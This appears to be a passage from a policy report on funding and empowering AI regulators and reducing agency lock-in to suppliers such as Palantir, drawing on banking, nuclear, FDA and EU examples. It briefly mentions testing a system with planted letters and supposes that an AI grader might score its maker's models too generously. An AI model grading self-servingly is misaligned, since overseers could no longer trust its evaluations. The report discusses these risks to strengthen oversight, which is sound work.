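Giving examiners access doesn't guarantee that they will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to fix its problems. Bank examiners at least have decades of accounting rules and the legal power to restrict a bank, while AI examiners would have neither unless Congress acted. Congress could more easily copy the rule that makes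 senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they supervised.

Nuclear regulation offers a safer way to collect fees. Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and the commission bills the industry for nearly all of it. A plant's owner can't withhold payment to punish a strict inspector. The commission also stations inspectors at every operating plant and has traditionally moved them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

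The industry's finances can influence the commission anyway. In late 2001 the commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running for several weeks past the shutdown date its staff had proposed. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce the owner's costs.

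AI companies could afford compulsory fees. If five companies split the cost of a $100 million testing center equally, each would pay $20 million. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending per year on computing for future models in early 2026.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of what companies may want in return for funding their regulator. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of its drug program, and the FDA negotiates review deadlines with the industry every five years. The money let it hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved within a decade. But a 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. Reviewers with a 30-day limit on testing an AI model could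 face similar pressure, and AI companies, unlike drug companies, aren't legally required to show that their products are safe.

The European Union has given its officials more legal power over frontier models. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. Under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models pose "systemic risks" should also give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

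The United States could adopt similar powers, since companies value the American market at least as much as the European one. They would solve the problem of access but not the shortage of testers. It is too early to judge the results in Europe, because the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months and has not yet shown how it would handle a company that fights an evaluation in court.

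### Contract terms that keep options open

An agency can strengthen its position without waiting for Congress by negotiating better terms before it signs. OMB already tells agencies to seek data portability, but they can go further. If the benefits agency bought Palantir's platform, it could ask for terms like these:

| Term | What the agency could require | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | All records, links, permissions and logs in a documented format at no extra charge | Another company loads a sample every year |
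| Open interfaces | Published connections that other companies' tools can use | A rival connects one small application |
| Right to test | Permission to attack the system with planted letters, and 30 days' notice of a new model | The assessor repeats the tests before the change |
| Exit plan | A year of help from the supplier's engineers after the contract ends, at prices fixed in advance | Staff rehearse moving one office |
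| Second supplier | A smaller contract with a rival for part of the work | Both process the same old claims |

These terms can save money even if the agency never leaves Palantir. In the earlier invented four-year example, the $60 million cost of moving let Palantir charge up to $45 million a year. If yearly export tests cut the cost of moving to $45 million, the most Palantir could charge would fall to about $41 million a year. At $500,000 a year, the tests would be a good investment, provided Palantir believed the agency might actually leave.

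Suppliers may charge more to accept such terms, and some terms are weaker than they look. A long-standing federal clause requires a contractor to help its successor for up to 90 days, which might not be enough time to move millions of records. Open interfaces also take engineering work. GAO reported in January 2025 that 14 of the 20 military programs it reviewed had used modular designs with open connections to some extent, but none had formally analyzed the costs and benefits.

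Keeping a second supplier is the most expensive option on the list, but it has the clearest example of success. In 2014 NASA paid both Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft for astronauts, and SpaceX began carrying crews in 2020. When Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. Two data platforms are harder to keep interchangeable than two spacecraft, because each has its own links, permissions and trained users. An agency could keep a second supplier for models and applications, where switching is easier, and focus on planning how it would leave the platform.

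### Building key systems in-house

Public ownership would give an agency rights it rarely gets with commercial software. If the benefits agency owned the code that matches claimants' records, it could inspect every line, and either fix flaws itself or hire any competent company to fix them. A supplier couldn't raise the license fee. Britain is having the same debate. Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026) argues that the country can't become a "truly sovereign digital state" without domestic capability.

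Many government software projects run late or fail, which is the usual objection to public ownership. The Defense Intelligence Agency's MARS database, for example, had been in development for eight years when Palantir challenged it. But contractors built several of the best-known failures, including the first version of HealthCare.gov, so these cases are better evidence against huge projects and weak management than against public ownership.

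The FBI has tried both relying on contractors and doing most of the work itself. In 2005 it abandoned a case-management system that a large contractor had built, after spending about $170 million. The replacement, Sentinel, also fell behind under a different large contractor. In 2010 the FBI took over most of the work with a small team that released the software in short stages. The team took longer than the FBI had promised, but agents began using the finished system in July 2012.

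In-house systems have their own weaknesses. GSA's inspector general reported in 2023 that the agency had misled others about whether Login.gov, its sign-in service, met a federal identity standard. In-house systems can also lose political support. The Internal Revenue Service built Direct File, a free tax-filing service, with help from the government's technology units. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025 before the administration ended it.

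For most agencies, owning a small part of the system is more practical than rebuilding everything Palantir sells. The benefits agency could employ 20 engineers to define its objects, matching rules and permissions in open formats, and buy the rest of the software. At $250,000 each, the engineers would cost $5 million a year, one-eighth of the platform's hypothetical price. They could also give contracting officers technical advice, as 18F once did.

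### Can AI make up for lost staff?

The Trump administration has promoted AI as a way for a smaller workforce to do more. In early 2025 Thomas Shedd, then head of GSA's technology services, told staff about an "AI-first" strategy that included coding agents for the government. The idea is much more plausible now. For example, CISA's search for flaws in government code could have taken many more people without Anthropic's Mythos.

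AI is most useful where people can easily check its answers. Engineers can run tests on a program it writes and confirm a flaw it reports by reproducing it. Its answers are harder to check when it monitors for intrusions. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which one is real, and an AI system correctly closes 95% of the harmless ones. Analysts would have only about 51 alerts a day left to read. But if the system also closed 2% of the real ones, it would miss about seven intrusions a year. Exhausted analysts might miss more, since people twice dismissed the alarms at Homeland Security. The agency would need to recheck a sample of closed alerts to find out.

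In an early attempt to use AI on contracts, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency wrote a tool in 2025 to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool read only the beginning of each contract and listed more than 1,000 as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Veterans Affairs said its employees reviewed contracts before canceling them. The tool used old, cheap models, and current ones would make far fewer such errors. But a better model would still have seen only the first few pages, a choice that someone who understood federal contracts might have questioned.

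AI could help agencies most by making it cheaper to leave a supplier. Coding agents can rewrite data pipelines, rebuild screens and compare the old system's results with the new one's. If they halved the cost of the hypothetical $60 million migration, the benefits agency would break even in three years instead of six. Employees would still have to decide whether two records belong to the same person and who may see a diagnosis, and an official would still have to sign the new authorization to operate.

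The testing center could also use models to write and grade its tests, which would let a few dozen people cover more subjects. But the companies it tests own most of the best models. A model might grade its maker's products too generously, and the maker could change or withdraw the model halfway through an evaluation. The center could reduce these risks by having several companies' models grade the same answers, keeping an open model on its own servers, and asking human experts to check a sample.
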